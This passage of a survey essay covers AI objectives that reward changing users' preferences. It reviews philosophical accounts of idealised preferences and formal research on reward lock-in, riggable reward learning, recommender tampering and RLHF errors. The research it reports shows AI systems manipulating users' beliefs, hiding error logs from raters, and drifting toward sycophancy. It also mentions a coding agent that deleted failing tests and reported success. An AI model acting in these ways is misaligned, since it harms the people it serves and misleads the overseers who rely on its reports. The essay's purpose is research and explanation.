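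The method also requires a common scale for measuring how strongly different selves feel. One scale Pettigrew considers scores each self's favourite option as 1 and its least favourite as 0. In the adoption example, the child-free life would then score 1 and parenthood only 0.25. This reverses the verdict, so someone who wanted a particular answer could get it by choosing the scale.

### What a better-informed person would want

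The assistant could serve what Alice would want if she fully understood her situation, rather than choosing between the earlier and later Alice. The economist John Harsanyi defended a standard of this kind in *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977). People's actual choices may rest on mistakes or haste, so he defined their true preferences as those they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in a state of mind suited to rational choice. He also left out antisocial preferences, such as sadism and envy, when adding up what is good for society.

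Harsanyi's standard works well for Owen. If he knew how freely the assistant gave praise and had gone through the costs of his café, he would probably stop wanting to quit his job.

However, a fully informed version of a person may not need the same things as the actual person. A beginner in chemistry needs an introductory textbook, for example, but her fully informed self would not. In *Facts and Values* (1986), Peter Railton therefore asks what the informed version of a person would want her actual self to want. His *Moral Realism*, published the same year, describes a traveller called Lonnie who feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want his actual self to want clear fluids instead.

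Eliezer Yudkowsky extended the idea to everyone at once in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), which proposes what a very powerful AI should do. The AI should work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had grown up further together. It should then act where those wishes agree. In his simplest example, someone picks box A because she thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, so in one sense she wants box B. Correcting her belief is uncontroversial, but growing up further together would change people's characters, and the result could depend on who influenced whom. If assistants had already changed what sort of people we wish we were, Yudkowsky's procedure would start from those altered wishes.

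David Sobel argues in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) that the perfectly informed adviser may be impossible. To compare two lives, the adviser would need to know what each is like from the inside. But what some lives are like depends partly on not knowing others. Growing up Amish and knowing nothing else feels different from living among the Amish with memories of a big city. Sobel considers having the adviser live each life in turn, forget it before starting the next, and recover all the memories at the end. But he sees no reason to trust the judgment of someone who has suddenly acquired them all.

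Connie Rosati raises a related objection in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995). She argues that what people can appreciate depends on their character, and that taking in so much information would change it. Learning the same things in a different order might produce a different adviser with different advice. The actual person could also reasonably ask why she should defer to someone so unlike her.

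Information may not settle which preferences should count, even in simple cases. Parfit imagines a volunteer who must decide whether some pleasure is worth some pain. The volunteer pictures both vividly before learning when they will happen. When told that the pain would come at once and the pleasure a year later, he slightly prefers to have neither. Then the experimenters correct themselves and say that the pleasure would come at once and the pain a year later. Parfit thinks the volunteer might now accept both, and that this need not involve any failure of imagination. Anyone working out the volunteer's informed preferences must decide whether to correct his greater concern for the near future as an error or respect it as a preference. Similarly, Alice might know the same facts about diet and disease before and after the soothing, yet disagree with her earlier self about how much her health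 at seventy matters.

Defenders of idealisation can reply that a rating can be improved without full information. Owen can learn that the assistant praises most plans without living every possible life. Correcting only the beliefs relevant to the choice avoids most of what Sobel and Rosati object to, and developers can try it with real people. Doing so can remove the effects of false beliefs, but it leaves open what to do about Alice, who was soothed but knows the facts.

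### Better off, as judged by themselves

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised nudges in *Nudge* (2008), judge them by whether they make people better off "as judged by themselves". Pettigrew reads this as asking whether someone would be glad of the nudge afterwards if she had all the relevant evidence, as much time as she needed and no irrational habits of thought. The test is hypothetical, since no one could meet those conditions.

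Even if a person's values don't change, applying the test requires a view about what counts as irrational. In one of Pettigrew's examples, someone who could pay £200 a month into a pension sticks with £140 because he cares much less about his retired self than about his present one. If that is irrational, the idealised version of him would welcome a nudge to pay more, but otherwise he may not. Pettigrew thinks we should nearly always use the person's own view of rationality, unless he holds it only because someone misled him about the arguments.

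The test has a worse problem when the influence changes the person doing the judging, as Paul and Sunstein themselves have noticed. Pettigrew's reluctant parent will be glad after adopting, whatever led him to adopt. Pettigrew compares the test to "I'll be glad I did it" reasoning, which the philosopher Elizabeth Harman has criticised. Suppose Deborah has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty, but waiting three months would remove that risk. She would love whichever child she had, so she would be glad if she didn't wait, but that is a poor reason not to wait.

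One repair is to require the person's approval both before and after the change. Alice's soothing fails this test because she would have been horrified by it beforehand, although she is glad of it now. But many good changes would fail too. A pupil who finds mathematics dull may object to extra lessons and later be thankful for them.

Agreement between a person's earlier and later preferences is not always reassuring either. Pettigrew describes someone who values parenthood at 128 and a child-free life at 120. If he adopts, he will value parenthood at only 12 and a child-free life at 8. He prefers parenthood both before and after, so a nudge to adopt would pass a test that requires only that the two preferences agree. But he would end up with a life he values at 12, when he could have kept one he valued at 120. RLHF could miss the same kind of loss because it usually relies on comparisons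 between answers. If an assistant made someone care less about everything without changing how she ranked things, her comparisons would not reveal the loss.

Pettigrew's own solution is to apply the test both before and after the nudge, each time using a weighted average of the values of all the person's selves. With three-quarters of the weight on the present self, parenthood scores 99 for the unhappy parent and the child-free life scores 120, so the nudge fails. The nudge passes for the reluctant parent who would come to value parenthood at 128, even though he currently prefers not to adopt. A nudger would have to know the person's weights, and Pettigrew admits that these are hard to discover and that many people have never settled on any.

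For people who haven't, Pettigrew would allow the nudge only with strong evidence that they would have set weights that favour it. Otherwise the government would be shaping its citizens' ends, which he likens to party propaganda in schools. He thinks such shaping is wrong because of the power of whoever does it, and that it stays wrong even if the person later endorses the result. He tentatively extends the point to others with great power over someone's life. A company whose assistant advises millions of people every day could well be one of them. If so, a later thumbs up from its users would not entitle the company to shape what they want.

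### Standards for the AI's role

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll and colleagues argue that preferences are the wrong target. They propose that an AI should meet standards suited to its social role, such as general-purpose assistant, and that the people it affects should negotiate and agree on those standards. An assistant advising Owen would then go through his costs because a good adviser does so, even if praise would earn a higher rating. Ratings would still be useful evidence of how well the assistant was doing its job.

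Roles can also capture differences that are lost when developers pool preferences. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) gives the example of a hospital, where nurses may focus on caring for the whole patient and speaking up for them, and physicians on diagnosis and treatment, though both follow the same basic principles of medical ethics. Averaging the two groups' preferences might produce a result that suits neither.

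But some AI systems have no settled role. A good therapist works towards the day when the client no longer needs therapy, while an entertainer hopes the audience will come back. Lena's assistant resembles a secretary, an adviser and a friend, and these roles call for different attitudes to her dependence. Somebody has to decide which standards apply. Li reports that when researchers asked historically disadvantaged groups in the United States what rules AI should follow, the groups came up with different rules from the developers'. Negotiation would give such groups a say, but Li warns that it also burdens them with producing and communicating their values, and that groups with fewer resources for this could lose out.

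Manipulation can also affect the negotiation of role standards. An agreement is a form of approval, and the negotiators may have spent years talking to the systems they are setting rules for. A company could influence them without changing any ratings. Role standards still have an advantage over private ratings, because people who don't use the assistant can help set them and can see when a developer tries to change them.

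### Judging how preferences form

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) still take preferences into account but would regulate how an AI changes them. They argue that people form preferences partly through interaction, so no AI can avoid influencing them. In their view, the AI should try to improve a person's well-being within five constraints, where well-being includes objective flourishing as well as satisfied preferences. The table applies these constraints to Alice after the soothing.

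| Constraint | What it requires | Alice after the soothing |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Limited conflict between her immediate wants, goals, identity and values | Probably met, since she no longer has a goal that her cravings oppose |
| Reflective endorsement | Limited dissatisfaction with how things went, judged by her final preferences | Met, since she is glad |
| Bounded influence | Preferences that stay within a set distance of where they would be under a baseline policy | Depends on the baseline and the distance |
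| Epistemic integrity | No expected increase in factual errors that shape her preferences | Met, if she knows the facts |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | Keeping her options open when it is unclear what she wants | Unclear, since she can still change her diet but may no longer think of it |

Soothing Alice could satisfy three of the five constraints, possibly because it worked so well. Her inner conflict ended when she gave up one side. Judging the outcome by her final preferences repeats the problem with Sunstein's test. The effect on her health could still count against the soothing as part of her well-being, but then someone has to decide how much health matters to a good life, and the later Alice may disagree.

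Most of the protection therefore has to come from bounded influence. Kanwal and Tran measure the distance between a person's expected preferences with the AI and under the baseline, add up those distances over time, and cap the total. If the AI leaves Alice's concern for her diet 5 points below the baseline for ten months, that adds 50 points to the total. A tutor who left a pupil 5 points fonder of mathematics for ten months would also add 50, because the measure depends only on how far preferences moved, whether or not the change was good. Kanwal and Tran suggest using a human tutor as the baseline in education, so that only the difference between the AI's influence and the tutor's would count toward the cap.

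They accept that comparison with no intervention is inadequate when someone's preferences already reflect addiction or discrimination, since protecting her may require changing them. They also say that other constraints are possible, and that choosing limits and baselines involves value judgments their framework leaves open. If the developer makes those judgments, it sets the limits on its own influence. It could choose as its baseline a rival assistant that soothes people just as much, and then nothing in Alice's year would count toward the limit.

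## Formal models of an AI that can change the preferences it is scored on

A developer who can't decide whether the earlier or the later Alice should count must still give the assistant some objective, and that objective will favour one of them. Formal models can show which one. In these models, numbers represent a person's preferences, the AI's actions can change those numbers, and researchers calculate what the AI would do if it met its objective as well as possible. The calculation can reveal that an objective unintentionally rewards changing people, but not how easily real people change or whether a real system would find the best strategy.

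### A reward function that can change

Reinforcement learning usually starts from a Markov decision process, which models an agent acting step by step. At each step, the agent takes an action in the current state of the world, the world moves to a new state with some probability, and a reward function that never changes scores the step. The agent looks for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that maximizes the expected total score over a number of steps called the horizon.

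Carroll and colleagues drop that assumption. Their Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process has five parts:

- $S$, the possible states of the world.
- $\Theta$, the possible cognitive states of the person, each written $\theta$.
- $A$, the actions open to the AI.
- $T$, the probability of each next state and next cognitive state, given the current ones and the AI's action.
- $R_\theta$, a separate reward function for each cognitive state.

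The AI's actions can therefore change the person as well as the world. A cognitive state includes anything that affects how the person rates a step, such as preferences, beliefs and moods, because current methods of learning from feedback don't separate these. Owen's false belief about his café and Alice's lost interest in her diet would both count as changes of reward function, although most of the philosophical accounts treat them very differently.

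In this model, a situation is normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best under every reward function the person could come to have. Someone then has to choose which reward function to judge policies by.

It defines influence by comparison with a policy of doing nothing, $\pi_{\text{noop}}$. If the AI does nothing, the person's cognitive states still follow some course, with some probability for each possible course. A policy influences the person if it changes those probabilities. An objective creates an influence incentive if every policy $\pi^*$ that is optimal under it influences the person:

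$$P(\theta_0, \ldots, \theta_{H-1} \mid \pi^*) \neq P(\theta_0, \ldots, \theta_{H-1} \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})$$

Here $H$ is the horizon. Under this definition, an objective has no influence incentive if some policy that doesn't influence the person scores as well as any other. The definition covers side effects, so an objective can have an influence incentive even if changing the person doesn't raise the AI's score.

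### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the paper's main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories at each step, which makes him a believer, or do nothing, which leaves him with his original views or returns him to them. Bob scores each action as follows:

| Who scores the step | AI does nothing | AI shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob with his original preferences | +10 | −100 |
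| Bob as a believer | −100 | +100 |

The best policy under his original preferences is never to show him this material, even if he has become a believer. The best policy under the believer's preferences is always to show it, even if he has stopped believing. No policy is best under both sets of preferences, so the case is normatively ambiguous.

Suppose the developer scores each step by what Bob wants at that step. The first exposure scores −100, because Bob doesn't yet believe, and each later one scores 100. Over $H$ steps, converting him scores $100(H-1) - 100$, while doing nothing scores $10H$. Doing nothing scores higher over one step (10 to −100) and two steps (20 to 0), but conversion scores higher over three (100 to 30), and its lead grows by 90 with every further step. If Bob had scored the first exposure at −1,000, conversion would still score higher from the thirteenth step on.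 The original Bob could make his penalty larger in proportion to the horizon, but Carroll and colleagues point out that the converted Bob could then raise his own scores, and so on without end.

Suppose instead that Bob scores every step at the end, using his final preferences. Converting him then gives the AI a higher score even if there is only one step. If the AI shows him the material, he ends up a believer and scores that step +100, and his original objection isn't counted. If the AI leaves him alone, he stays unconverted and scores the step +10.

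Scoring by Bob's initial preferences protects him if he starts out unconverted, since three exposures score −300 and doing nothing scores 30. But if he starts out as a believer, three more exposures score 300 and leaving him alone scores −300. If he drifted back to his old views, the AI would score highest by converting him again, against his current wishes. The paper calls this reward lock-in. Collecting fresh feedback might not help, because a believer would ask to remain one.

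Lock-in can also prevent harmless changes. In another of the paper's examples, a person and a robot play a cooking game in which the person comes to enjoy whichever task they do. A player who at first cares only about delivering plates might pick up an onion and come to like handling onions. A robot scored by the player's initial preferences would have a reason to stop the player from ever picking one up.

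### The eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. For each one, the table shows what an AI pursuing it would do to Bob if he started with his original preferences, and a flaw they find in the objective.

| Objective | How it scores the AI | Result for Bob | Flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Each step by the person's preferences at that step | Converts him if there are three or more steps | Rewards making people easier to please |
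| Final reward | Every step by the preferences the person ends with | Converts him even with one step | Ignores what the person wanted earlier |
| Initial reward | Every step by the preferences the person starts with | Leaves him alone | Can lock people in, and can still change them |
| Natural shifts reward | Each step by the preferences the person would have had without the AI | Leaves him alone | Gives up improving on that course, and can still change people |
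| Constrained real-time reward | As real-time reward, but allows only policies that do not influence the person | Leaves him alone | Rules out good influence, and may allow little besides inaction |
| Myopic reward | Only the next step, by the person's current preferences | Leaves him alone | Makes the AI less capable, and still allows quick forms of influence |
| Privileged reward | Every step by one set of preferences that somebody has judged correct | Depends on the set | Requires that judgment, and can still lead people away from the chosen preferences |
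| ParetoUD | Allows only policies at least as good as inaction by every reachable set of preferences | Leaves him alone | Often allows only inaction |

An AI scored by someone's initial preferences can still do best by changing that person's preferences. The paper's example is Derek, adapted from Parfit. His greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy, and his AI assistant can motivate him to become one. Once he is a poet, he hates it and scores each step at −10. But the assistant is scored by his initial preferences, which favour a life of poetry, so it does best by pushing him into that life and keeping him there.

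Natural shifts reward has the same result, because without the assistant Derek would have stayed ambitious and never become a poet. Under final reward, the best policy pushes him to write until the last step and then stops, presumably so that he is ambitious again when he evaluates the outcome. Real-time reward, which was disastrous for Bob, leaves Derek alone. So an objective that does well in one case can do badly in another.

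Real-time reward can favor influencing a person who prefers inaction both before and after the influence. In one of the paper's cases, the person's initial preferences give inaction a score of 5 and influence a score of 0. After influence, the scores are 25 for inaction and 20 for influence. Inaction is better by 5 points under both sets of preferences. But over three steps, doing nothing earns 15, while influencing the person twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. The AI gains by moving the person to a state where both scores are higher. Whether the higher scores mean that the person is better off depends on whether the two selves' scores are on a common scale, which is also a problem for Pettigrew's weighted average.

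ParetoUD avoids comparing scales. The "UD" stands for unambiguous desirability, which requires that for every reachable cognitive state $\theta$, the expected total score under $R_\theta$ be at least as high with the AI's policy as with inaction:

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \geq EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for all } \theta \in \Theta$$

Among the policies that pass, the AI must choose one for which no other passing policy is better by some preferences and worse by none. This works well for Taylor, who is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. Taylor's current preferences, and those Taylor would have as a cook or as a teacher, all rank staying stuck last, so the AI may encourage either career.

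But each reachable self can veto an action. Every exposure is 110 points worse than doing nothing by Bob's original preferences, so the AI may not show him anything. If the AI considered offering Bob a lesson in checking sources, the believer he could become might hate the idea, and that would be enough to forbid it, even if Bob never became a believer. The more ways an AI has of changing people, the more possible selves it must satisfy, including selves that only manipulation could produce. Carroll and colleagues accept that inaction will often be the only option left, and suggest that this may be a reason to ask whether anyone should build the system at all.

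Which objective RLHF resembles depends on what counts as a step. If each word of a reply is a step, RLHF resembles final reward, because the rater reads the whole reply before judging it. If the whole reply is one step, RLHF resembles myopic reward, because training usually considers only the next reply. Training a chatbot on a single rating at the end of each conversation would come close to final reward. Having users rate every reply and maximising the sum of those ratings over the conversation would be closer to real-time reward.

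These comparisons assume that the conversation reveals the person's cognitive state and that different people change in the same ways. If either assumption is false, the reward model mixes judgments that many people made in different moods. Carroll and colleagues liken the result to a privileged reward, except that nobody judged it to be correct.

### How far ahead the AI looks

Since converting Bob did not pay over one or two steps, a developer might hope to prevent such influence by keeping the horizon short. The paper proves a theorem about what happens when the horizon is long. It covers cases where the person has two possible reward functions, the AI's actions have predictable effects, and a change from the first function to the second is permanent. Let $\bar{r}$ be the average real-time reward per step in the long run, and suppose that for some positive number $\epsilon$:

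$$\bar{r}_{\text{after influence}} - \bar{r}_{\text{best without influence}} > \epsilon$$

Then, for any sufficiently long horizon, every optimal policy under real-time reward influences the person. Bringing about the change loses a fixed amount of reward, while the total gain grows with every step. If the change loses 500 points and then brings in 2 extra points per step, the gain makes up for the loss after 250 steps. The theorem doesn't cover Bob's case, because he reverts when the AI does nothing, but the reasoning is similar. The theorem holds whether or not the change is harmful, and the necessary horizon may be too long to matter in practice.

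Short horizons also cause problems, which the paper illustrates with clickbait. Suppose a trusting reader gives 5 points to a good news story and 8 to a clickbait headline, but someone who has just fallen for clickbait gives only 1 point to whatever comes next. A system that looks one step ahead chooses clickbait because it scores higher. Over two steps, starting with clickbait earns only 9 points because the reader loses trust, while two news stories earn 10. The best two-step plan is still to show news and then clickbait, which earns 13, because the lost trust no longer matters after the last step. This matches the paper's result that, under real-time reward, the optimal policy shows news until the final step and then shows clickbait.

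According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. But a longer horizon may give a system time to make people addicted. Influencing people can also be worthwhile for the system only over medium horizons. In one case the paper constructs, influence becomes possible at two steps but is worthwhile only from six to fifteen.

It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system looks. A recommender might choose one video at a time, but pick the one it predicts will lead to the longest viewing session. If its developers keep retraining it on the results of its choices, under idealised conditions it will end up with the same policy as a system that plans ahead.

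### Learning processes that an AI can rig

These examples assume that the AI knows how Bob or Derek would score everything. In practice it has to learn what people want, and it may be able to affect the answer by choosing whom to ask, or whether to ask. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) study agents that learn a reward function while trying to maximise it. They call the learning process riggable if the agent's behaviour can change the reward function that it expects, on average, to learn. A process is uninfluenceable if what the agent learns depends only on facts about the world that it can discover but not change.

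In their example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and that parent's answer is final. Reward is easier to earn in banking, so a banker gets 10 and a doctor gets 1. If the parents are certain to agree but the child doesn't know which career they favor, the process is uninfluenceable, because asking either one reveals the same fact. If the child knows that the mother will say banking and the father medicine, the process is riggable, and the child asks the mother because banking gives more reward.

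If asking the mother takes away 1 point, the child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 point available from asking the father. Yet the child would score 1 point more by not asking her, whether as a future banker (10 instead of 9) or a future doctor (1 instead of 0). An agent with a riggable learning process may thus accept a certain loss under every reward function it might learn, in order to learn the one that gives it a higher score.

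A process is unriggable if the agent's behaviour can't change the average result. But an agent can still have a reason to manipulate an unriggable process. Armstrong and colleagues describe a chess-playing agent that is assigned white or black by a coin toss. Before the toss, the agent can choose to swap its goals, so that it earns reward when its opponent wins. The side it is rewarded for is still equally likely to be white or black, so the process is unriggable. The agent will nevertheless choose the swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

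The researchers also trained simple agents in a small grid containing two parents, a pile of money and a stethoscope. In one version, both parents would say medicine if asked, and the standard agent learned not to ask. While it remained uncertain, it could count half the value of the money, so it went for the money. It expected a score of 4.9 but scored −0.1 by the parents' standard. An assistant could likewise score higher by never asking Alice whether she still wants to eat well.

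The proposed remedy is to make the agent's goal depend on something it cannot affect. An agent that must follow whatever instruction someone puts in an envelope an hour from now could gain by writing the instruction itself. The agent could not gain this way if it had to follow the instruction that person would have written had the agent never been switched on. In the grid, a version of this remedy led the agent to the stethoscope, for a score of 0.9. But developers usually want to correct a system as it runs, and Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process that people can modify this way will almost certainly be riggable.

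### Giving the AI no credit for changing preferences

Another approach leaves the AI able to affect preferences but removes the reward for doing so. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call a part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what state it should be in and easy to cause harm by deliberately changing it. Someone's political views are an example, since it may be unethical even to write down a ranking of them. The proposal is to credit an action only with effects on reward that do not pass through the delicate part. In place of the preferences that the action $a$ would produce, the calculation uses those that would have followed a default action $\bar{a}$:

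$$\text{score}(a) = U(a, Z_{\bar{a}})$$

Here $U$ is the total reward and $Z_{\bar{a}}$ is the delicate part as it would have been after the default action.

Suppose a news app can show a reader a balanced report that will get 5 clicks today or an angry one that will get 4. Tomorrow it will show an angry report either way, which will get 3 clicks from a calm reader and 9 from one who saw an angry report today. Under an ordinary objective, the angry report scores 4 + 9 = 13 and the balanced one scores 5 + 3 = 8. If the default action leaves the reader calm, the angry report scores only 4 + 3 = 7 under the path-specific objective, while the balanced one still scores 8. The app then shows the balanced report and gains nothing by making the reader angry.

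But if the angry report were worth 6 clicks today, it would win by 9 to 8 on its immediate appeal, and the reader would become angrier as a side effect. Farquhar and colleagues therefore also require the delicate part to be stable, meaning that unintended effects on it are unlikely to be bad. They compare a stable part to a puzzle box that opens if someone presses the right spots but survives careless handling. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, but say that nobody yet knows how to prove that a system is stable. Carroll and colleagues are more doubtful, and point out that the recommender system Farquhar and colleagues simulated was not stable.

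Experiments also can't identify the path-specific effect beyond a single step, because no user both sees the angry report and keeps the preferences of someone who didn't. Developers would have to rely on a causal model of how users change, and an error in that model could lead them to reward the AI for the influence they wanted to exclude.

### Simulated recommender systems

Most of these examples give the best possible policy without showing that a learning algorithm would find it. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) tested whether an algorithm would find such a policy in a simple simulation of media recommendation. They used Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run value of each action by trial and error. The algorithm learned to recommend items that shifted the simulated users' preferences in ways that raised its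 reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans also argue that remedies for similar forms of tampering would not work here.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tried to predict such shifts before a system is deployed. Their method uses past behaviour to learn how users' preferences respond to recommendations, then estimates how a new recommender would change those preferences. It counts a shift as safe if the preferences stay close to a reference point, such as the users' initial preferences or those they would have developed under random recommendations. In simulations, recommenders penalized for other shifts kept preferences much closer to the reference points. The estimates also ranked the recommenders in the same order as measurements made with full knowledge of the simulated users.

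These results are evidence about the algorithms more than about people. The researchers designed the simulated users to have preferences that could change, so the simulations can't show how much real users' preferences would change. Real users' true preferences aren't recorded anywhere, so researchers can't check the estimates against them. They can test whether the model predicts clicks, but they still need a theory of how clicks reflect preferences. Two theories might predict the same clicks but have different implications for whether preferences had changed.

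### The no-AI baseline and the meaning of the numbers

Most of these methods require knowing what would have happened without the AI's influence. Armstrong and colleagues imagine never switching the agent on, Farquhar and colleagues use a default action, and the recommender study can use random recommendations. Many products have no obvious way to do nothing. A news feed has to show something, so in the clickbait case Carroll and colleagues treat showing good journalism as inaction, a choice they admit is somewhat arbitrary. If the feed had shown clickbait before, a developer could just as easily have treated clickbait as inaction, and switching to good journalism would then have counted as influence.

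Even a perfect baseline would not show whether a change was good. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her sofa. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or do nothing. While tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at +10. Once she has exercised and feels energetic, she scores a nudge at +100 and being left alone at −100, and she wants the AI to nudge her even when she is tired. These scores are identical to Bob's, and they would also fit a pupil who dreads mathematics lessons until a good tutor makes them enjoyable.

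A general formula that uses only these numbers must therefore treat Bob, Diana and the pupil alike. Real-time reward converts Bob and gets Diana to exercise, while ParetoUD leaves them both alone. The numbers may leave out something important, such as the truth of what Bob comes to believe or Diana's long-standing wish to be fit. Carroll and colleagues agree that the description is incomplete, but doubt that anyone could list everything relevant and get people to put numbers on it. The developer of a fitness app might avoid the problem by choosing an objective that suits exercise. This is harder for a general-purpose assistant, which may talk to Bob, Diana and the pupil on the same day.

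The model also can't directly represent what people want their future preferences to be. Diana can score a nudge, but she can't separately score becoming someone who likes nudges. Kanwal and Tran extend the model by dividing preferences into immediate wants, practical goals, identity and values, which can change at different speeds and conflict with one another. This could distinguish some of the cases. The nudge goes against what Diana wants now but may serve a goal she has had for years, while Bob's conversion may change his values. But the pupil may have no goal that the lessons serve, and someone still has to decide which kind of preference should prevail when they conflict.

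Kanwal and Tran review psychological evidence that people often work out their preferences while answering a question, so the question can affect the answer. For example, people are more likely to favour a medical treatment when told its survival rate than when told the equivalent death rate. This raises a further problem for all the models in which each cognitive state has fixed scores. Bob's −100 and +100 might also depend on how someone asked him.

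## Mathematical results on how raters' errors pass into a trained model

An AI can also get high ratings it doesn't deserve without changing what anyone wants, as the coding agent did when it deleted the failing tests and reported success. Researchers have analysed how such mistaken ratings affect a model trained with RLHF, assuming that people's preferences stay fixed. That assumption removes the difficulty in Bob's case because it leaves a single standard for judging the trained model.

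### Raters who see only part of the work

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) considers a rater who sees a record of the AI's work, such as a log, and forms a belief about what happened. The rater then chooses between two records by judging how good the work behind each probably was. A reward model fitted to these choices in the usual way learns how good the work looks, and RLHF then trains the AI towards whatever looks best.

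In one of the paper's examples, an agent has to install graphics drivers and then CUDA, a software package that needs them. The drivers are worth 1 point to the user. A successful CUDA installation adds 10 points and a failed one subtracts 5. The agent can also suppress error messages, which keeps a failure out of the log, and a hidden failure subtracts 1 point more than a visible one. Suppose the installation works half the time. When the log mentions only the drivers, the rater thinks it equally likely that the agent hid a failure or that it never tried to install CUDA.

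| After installing the drivers, the agent | True average value | Value as it looks to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 |
| Tries CUDA and logs any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides any error | 3 | 4.5 |

A hidden failure is worth 1 − 5 − 1 = −5, but the rater averages that with the 1 point for stopping and scores the log at −2. Hiding errors is therefore worth (11 − 5)/2 = 3 but appears to the rater to be worth (11 − 2)/2 = 4.5, and RLHF trains the agent to hide them.

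Lang and colleagues define two ways in which this can go wrong. Both compare the trained policy with a reference policy, usually the one that is truly best:

- Deceptive inflation: the policy looks better to raters than the reference does, and raters overestimate it by more on average.
- Overjustification: the policy is truly worse than the reference, and raters underestimate it by less on average.

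Hiding errors counts as deceptive inflation because it raises the average overestimate from 0 to 1.5. The definition doesn't require intent, so it avoids the dispute about whether AI systems have intentions.

More suspicious raters would help in this case, because honest logging would look better than hiding if they thought a silent log had more than a five in six chance of hiding a failure. But suspicion can cause overjustification. Suppose the installation works only one time in ten, and raters are 90% sure that a silent log hides a failure. The agent should stop after the drivers, which is worth 1 point, but stopping also leaves a silent log, which raters score at −4.4. Trying CUDA with full logging is worth −2.5, and raters score it correctly. RLHF therefore trains the agent to attempt an installation that will probably fail, because the full log shows raters that no failure is hidden.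 Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting going over last week's work and leaves no time to plan the next steps.

They prove that if the same events always leave the same record, one or both of these problems must occur whenever RLHF selects a policy that is worse than the best one. The amount by which a policy looks better than it is equals raters' average overestimate of it minus their average underestimate. The policy RLHF selects looks better than the best policy but is worse, so this difference must be larger for the selected policy. Raters must therefore overestimate it more, underestimate it less, or both.

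The proof also assumes that the record depends only on what happened, so the AI can't alter it directly. This assumption excludes a case that Lang and colleagues mention but don't analyze, in which an AI managing someone's savings falsely assures the owner that the savings are growing. It also excludes the coding agent that reported success.

### When ratings reveal the true preferences

A developer who knew what raters believed on seeing each log could try to correct for it. Let $G$ be the true value of each course of events, and $\mathbf{B}$ a table of the rater's beliefs, so that $\mathbf{B}G$ lists how good each record looks. Lang and colleagues show that another set of values $\tilde{G}$ would produce exactly the same ratings if and only if

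$$\tilde{G} = G + G' + c, \quad \text{where } \mathbf{B}G' = 0$$

The constant $c$ makes no difference to what the AI should do, and $G'$ must be a change that could come from giving each state of the world a different reward. Ratings reveal the true preferences if the only such $G'$ is zero, but otherwise no number of ratings is enough to identify them.

In the CUDA example, ratings can't determine the true value of each outcome. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages. If raters think both cases equally likely, their ratings reveal only the average value of the two. The true values are both 10, but the ratings would be the same if a success were worth 0 with normal logging and 20 with errors suppressed. An AI trained on those incorrect values would suppress errors even though the developer had modelled the raters perfectly.

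In another example, an agent is supposed to install NumPy, a Python package, and a silent log could mean either that the installation worked or that the agent never tried. The rater's preferences can be recovered here because other logs show the value of not trying. Suppose that value is 1, and a rater who thinks there is a 10% chance of success scores the silent log at 1.5. Success must then be worth 6, since 0.1 × 6 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.5.

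Lang and colleagues tried the correction on a simulated rater in four settings where ordinary RLHF chose the wrong policy. The correction chose the right policy in three of them, though they attribute one of these successes to luck. They also prove that, when the preferences can be recovered, a small mistake about the rater's beliefs causes only a small error in the result.

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, assume that people judge by a few features, such as whether a robot hand grasped a ball, since real raters don't assign a probability to every possible sequence of events. In an early experiment, raters watching a video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. A developer who knew about the mistake could credit the approval to grasping, which is what the raters thought they saw. Lang and Forré also show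 that the developer doesn't need an exact model of the raters' beliefs, only one that can represent everything the true model can and still leaves no ambiguity. They suggest building such models from existing AI systems, but haven't tested this. Other options are to show raters everything in a sample of cases, or to let them question the AI about what it did.

### How training amplifies a lean towards agreement

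Even a rater who sees everything may favour an answer because it agrees with the user. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) trace how this error passes from the ratings into the trained model. They consider requests that signal a false belief, such as when someone asks whether unused muscle becomes fat and adds that they think it does. Each answer $y$ either agrees with the belief ($A = 1$) or corrects it ($A = 0$). A model's sycophancy is the rate at which it agrees with such beliefs.

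Let $r$ be the reward for an answer and $k$ the strength of training, which is 1 divided by the weight of the drift penalty. In this notation, ideal training multiplies each answer's original probability by $e^{kr}$ and rescales. Shapira and colleagues derive from this the exact change in the chance of agreeing:

$$P_{\text{trained}}(A=1) - P_{\text{original}}(A=1) = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(A,\, e^{kr})}{E[e^{kr}]}$$

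The covariance and the average are taken over the original model's answers. Training increases agreement exactly when the covariance is positive, which means that agreeing answers have a larger average weight $e^{kr}$ than corrections.

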